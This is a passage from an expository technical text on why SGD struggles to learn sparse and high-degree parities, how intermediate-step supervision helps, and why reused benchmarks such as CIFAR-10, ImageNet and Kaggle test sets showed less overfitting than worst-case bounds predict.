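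For deeper networks and targets with several hidden directions, the same exponent p − 1 applies if κ stays bounded and the input dimension is much larger than the width of the first layer. Barzilai and Shamir consider a bounded κ plausible for typical networks but do not prove it. They expect larger batches to require the same number of examples, although SGD may then need fewer steps.

The theorem's assumptions exclude the known ways around the bound. SGD never uses an example twice, and with the correlation loss the label enters the gradient only as a multiplier. The sparsely connected network that quickly finds one relevant bit lacks the dense random first layer the theorem requires. In the artificial network that learns parities, the gradients of some neurons vanish during training, which makes κ infinite. Barzilai and Shamir leave open whether κ becomes large only in artificial networks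 of this kind.

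## Testing the predictions in training runs and on reused test sets

Lower bounds for query algorithms and for SGD rest on assumptions that an ordinary training run may not meet, so it helps to test predictions in practice. Two are easy to test. The first is that the number of steps SGD needs to learn a parity of s hidden bits among d should grow roughly as dˢ. Training runs on small problems support this, with some exceptions. The second is that researchers who keep reusing a test set should end up with scores that are too high. This effect has been far smaller in practice than in the worst case.

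### How to measure the exponent

The figure dˢ reflects the number of possible subsets, which is about dˢ/s! when s is small. But query bounds count queries, and one gradient step on m hidden neurons makes about md of them. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that standard fully connected networks need on the order of d^(s−1) steps for s of at least 2. An experiment should therefore record the batch size and the number of examples as well as the number of steps. A suitable protocol is:

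1. Fix s and vary d, then repeat for other values of s. Choose a new hidden subset for each run.
2. Draw new examples at every step, so that overfitting cannot affect the result.
3. Test accuracy on further new examples, and record the first step at which it is clearly above 50 per cent. With 8,192 test examples, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is about 0.55 percentage points, so 55 per cent is a safe threshold even after thousands of checks.
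4. Repeat from many random starting points. Report the median time and the share of runs that never succeed.
5. Plot the logarithm of the time against the logarithm of d. If the time is c·d^α, the points lie on a line with slope α.
6. Save the weights or gradients along the way, to see whether they pick out the hidden bits before accuracy rises.

If the median rises from 2,000 steps at d = 20 to 16,000 at d = 40, for example, the exponent is 3. But polynomial and exponential growth can look alike over a narrow range of d. Between 10 and 40 bits, d³ and 1.15ᵈ both grow by a factor of about 65. Between 10 and 100 bits, d³ grows 1,000-fold and 1.15ᵈ about 290,000-fold.

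### Sparse parities across architectures

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 network configurations on parities of two to four bits in inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits. The networks ranged from single neurons with unusual activation functions to two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, and batch sizes ranged from 1 to 1,024. For every combination of network, parity and batch size, with at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more.

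In finer measurements with 1,000 runs per setting, the median time followed a power of d for small d, with an exponent that grew with s. The exponent increased at larger d. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift away from their starting point, where the gradient was informative, before SGD has processed enough examples. The exponents fitted to small problems may therefore underestimate the time needed for large ones. The success criterion is also generous, since most runs can fail and only the best learning rate counts.

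SGD does not seem to be trying subsets at random until it finds the right one. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so some runs would finish very early, but none of a million runs did. Widening the network should also speed up a random search, just as running many searches at once would, but the time stopped improving at large widths. The networks could still learn a parity of three bits among 50 when 49 per cent of the labels were wrong, so they are not performing Gaussian elimination either.

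### Progress behind a flat accuracy curve

A calculation by Barak and colleagues shows where the signal comes from. Take one ReLU neuron with all its weights equal to 1, inputs of 1 and −1, and the correlation loss −y·f(x). The gradient for bit i is

−E[y·xᵢ·1(Σxⱼ ≥ 0)],

where the last factor is 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If i is a hidden bit, y·xᵢ is a parity of s − 1 bits, because xᵢ² = 1. Otherwise it is a parity of s + 1 bits. A majority vote is more strongly correlated with the smaller parity. For s = 4 and d = 51, the gradient has size 0.0011 at the hidden bits and 0.00007 elsewhere. Detecting the difference takes close to a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, and in general the number grows as d^(s−1).

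Accuracy can stay near 50 per cent long after the weights have begun to reflect this signal. Suppose 400 bits form four groups of 100, with one hidden bit in each group. The network multiplies four weighted sums, one per group, and all weights start at 1. With the correlation loss, the expected gradient is zero except at the four hidden bits. Their weights share a common value w, which under very small steps follows

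dw/dt = w³, so w = 1/√(1 − 2t).

The weight becomes infinite at t = 0.5. At t = 0.48, 96 per cent of the way there, it has grown from 1 to 5. But each group has 99 other weights that still equal 1, and their combined effect is about twice as large as this weight's, so accuracy is about 51 per cent. Almost all the improvement in accuracy comes in the last 4 per cent of the time.

Barak and colleagues found that, in real training runs, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grows while the loss is flat. It behaves differently when the labels are pure noise, so it reveals progress that the loss does not show. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that SGD has learned nothing.

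### Sign SGD and the query bound

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, showed that a modified SGD can match the query lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Their sign SGD replaces each coordinate of the batch gradient with 1 or −1 according to its sign, or with 0 if the coordinate is small. All weights start at 1 or −1, and each step also shrinks them by a fixed proportion η.

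In about half of the neurons, the gradient pushes the weights of the hidden bits in the direction they already point. This push, of size η, exactly offsets the shrinkage, so these weights stay at 1 or −1. The gradient for the other bits is close to zero, so sign SGD rounds it to zero and their weights shrink toward zero. In the remaining neurons, all the weights shrink, so soon only the neurons that respond to the hidden bits affect the output.

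This takes on the order of log d steps with batches of about d^(s−1) examples. Each example supplies d derivatives per neuron, so the number of queries is about dˢ. A large batch can thus remove almost all of the predicted growth in the number of steps, but the number of examples grows instead.

The accompanying experiments averaged ten runs per setting. Accuracy was 99.7 per cent for two hidden bits among 8, 97.8 per cent for three among 16 and 96.9 per cent for four among 20. The method works at this scale, but d, the width and the batch size all change with s, so the results cannot confirm an exponent. The largest problem has only 4,845 possible subsets. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which tests another modified optimiser, also varies s and d together, with two hidden bits among 400, three among 100 and four among 50.

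Sign SGD has an advantage on this task because it treats each coordinate separately, and parities depend on individual coordinates. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse if the data come in an unknown coordinate system. Their network also uses the activation function zˢ, so its designer has to know how many bits the parity depends on.

### Parities of many bits

When about half of the bits matter, the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with d. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) tested this case with a two-layer ReLU network of width 10d, wide enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d increased. At around d = 30, the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time. These results agree with the query bound, but they do not rule out success with another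 network or more training time.

Standard networks also have difficulty learning the parity of all d bits, but the bound does not explain this failure. If the target is always this one function, a query learner can output it without making any queries.

The starting weights matter a great deal. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, trained four-layer networks on the parity of all 50 input bits. The networks learned it when each starting weight was randomly set to 1 or −1. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 to these weights still allowed some learning, but larger noise prevented it. With more input bits, even the small amounts of noise prevented learning. The pattern was the same whether training used new examples at every step or a fixed training set.

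Weights of 1 and −1 help because the input to each hidden neuron, w·x, then determines the parity. This input equals d minus twice the number of positions where w and x have opposite signs. Whether that count is odd or even determines the product of all the wⱼxⱼ, which is the desired parity multiplied by a sign fixed by w. The output layer only has to combine the neurons with the right signs, and Abbe and colleagues prove that a single full gradient step on the output weights can do this. Starting weights drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2 did not work in their experiments, so it is not enough for the weights to be discrete.

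Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that a two-layer ReLU network with normally distributed starting weights will fail to learn any fixed parity of enough bits. The proof assumes the correlation loss and training on population gradients with added normal noise. The gradient is typically exponentially small in the number of bits in the parity, so the weights follow an almost random path. The noise is not adversarial, unlike the noise in most query bounds.

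The constants in the theorem are large. With 3,000 input bits, 1,000 neurons, a million steps and a standard deviation of 0.01 for both the noise and the starting weights, the theorem applies only if at least about 1,500 bits matter. The theorem supports the explanation that gradients carry too little signal, but it does not predict the failures observed at 30 bits.

### Training on intermediate steps

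Parities become much easier if the training data include intermediate results. Suppose 8 of 64 bits are hidden, and each example also lists the running products z₁ to z₈. Here z₁ is the first hidden bit, z₂ is the product of the first two, and z₈ is the label. A query may now use these extra values. With z₀ = 1, the function

z_(m−1)·z_m·xᵢ

has an average of 1 if i is the m-th hidden bit and 0 otherwise. The learner can find all eight bits with 8 × 64 = 512 queries and a tolerance of 0.4. With final labels alone, there are about 4.4 billion subsets to distinguish. The lower bound for parities remains true, but it does not apply to these richer examples.

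The learner can write down all 512 queries in advance, which suggests that very few gradient steps might be enough. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient step. The model combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, and training supplies the correct earlier results at each stage. Even partial help makes the problem easier. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* points out that revealing one bit of a three-bit parity leaves a two-bit problem.

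Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had observed a similar effect in 2017 with images of sloping lines. The label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. Networks given the direction of each line as well as the label did much better after 2,500 steps than networks given only the label did after 20,000, and the gap grew quickly with the number of images.

Recent transformer experiments tested extra labels and extra computation separately, and only the extra labels helped. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained only on the final answer reached 66 per cent accuracy on parities of 8 bits and 50 per cent on longer ones. Adding meaningless filler symbols in place of intermediate steps did not help. But when the training labels also included the running result at each position, 15 of 18 networks solved the task without writing any steps before answering.

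Two theoretical papers reach a compatible conclusion. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then learn to give the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removes the steps in log₂ s stages, where s is the number of hidden bits, so eight bits take three stages. The final networks can compute the parity without written steps, so direct training is hard because the right weights are hard to find. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) lets a transformer learn its own numerical intermediate steps while it trains on successively longer parities. This works substantially better than training on the same sequence of tasks without such steps.

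Training data with correct steps does not always make learning easy. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies data from two sources that reach the same answers by different steps. Under cryptographic assumptions, learning from both sources can be hard even if every example is labelled with its source, although learning from either source alone would be easy. The difficulty arises when the learner cannot predict which source would handle a new input.

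### What happened to reused test sets

With 1,000 random features and 10,000 test examples, the classifier in the voting example would score about 10 percentage points too high. If researchers instead fixed 1,000 classifiers in advance, all their scores would be within about 2.3 points of their true values, with 95 per cent confidence.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Published models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images, drops that at first look like severe overfitting.

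The models kept almost the same ranking on the new test set, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than one point on the new images. If reuse had caused the drop, those gains should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in the selection of the new images. Correcting for it reduced an 11.7-point drop to about 3.6 points.

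In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a platform where entrants repeatedly see their scores on one part of the test data and are finally ranked on another. When the two parts are random portions of the same data, a difference in difficulty cannot explain a systematic gap between the scores. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Later studies with new test data for handwritten digits and for questions about Wikipedia articles also found that reusing test sets had done little damage.

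There are several plausible explanations:

- **Similar models.** Horia Mania and colleagues showed in 2019 that reuse does less harm when models make similar predictions. If two models disagree on 5 per cent of 10,000 examples, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points. For two unrelated models with 75 per cent accuracy, it is about 0.61.
- **Many classes.** A random guess among 1,000 classes is almost always wrong, so its score reveals little about the labels. Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt proved that the worst-case bias falls as the number of classes grows.
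- **Ordinary research habits.** Researchers mostly fit models to training data and use the test score to choose among them. They rarely combine hundreds of test scores into a new classifier, as the voting example does.

None of these explanations rules out overfitting by someone who deliberately exploits the test set. In 2015, Hardt described a simple voting method that uses only reported scores. He calculated that it could have lifted an entrant in a contest to predict hospital stays from around 150th place into the top ten of the public leaderboard, without any progress on the prediction problem. Automated searches that optimise the test score directly may also behave more like this entrant than like the researchers in the studies above. With Avrim Blum, Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, so that entrants can no longer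 exploit small chance differences.
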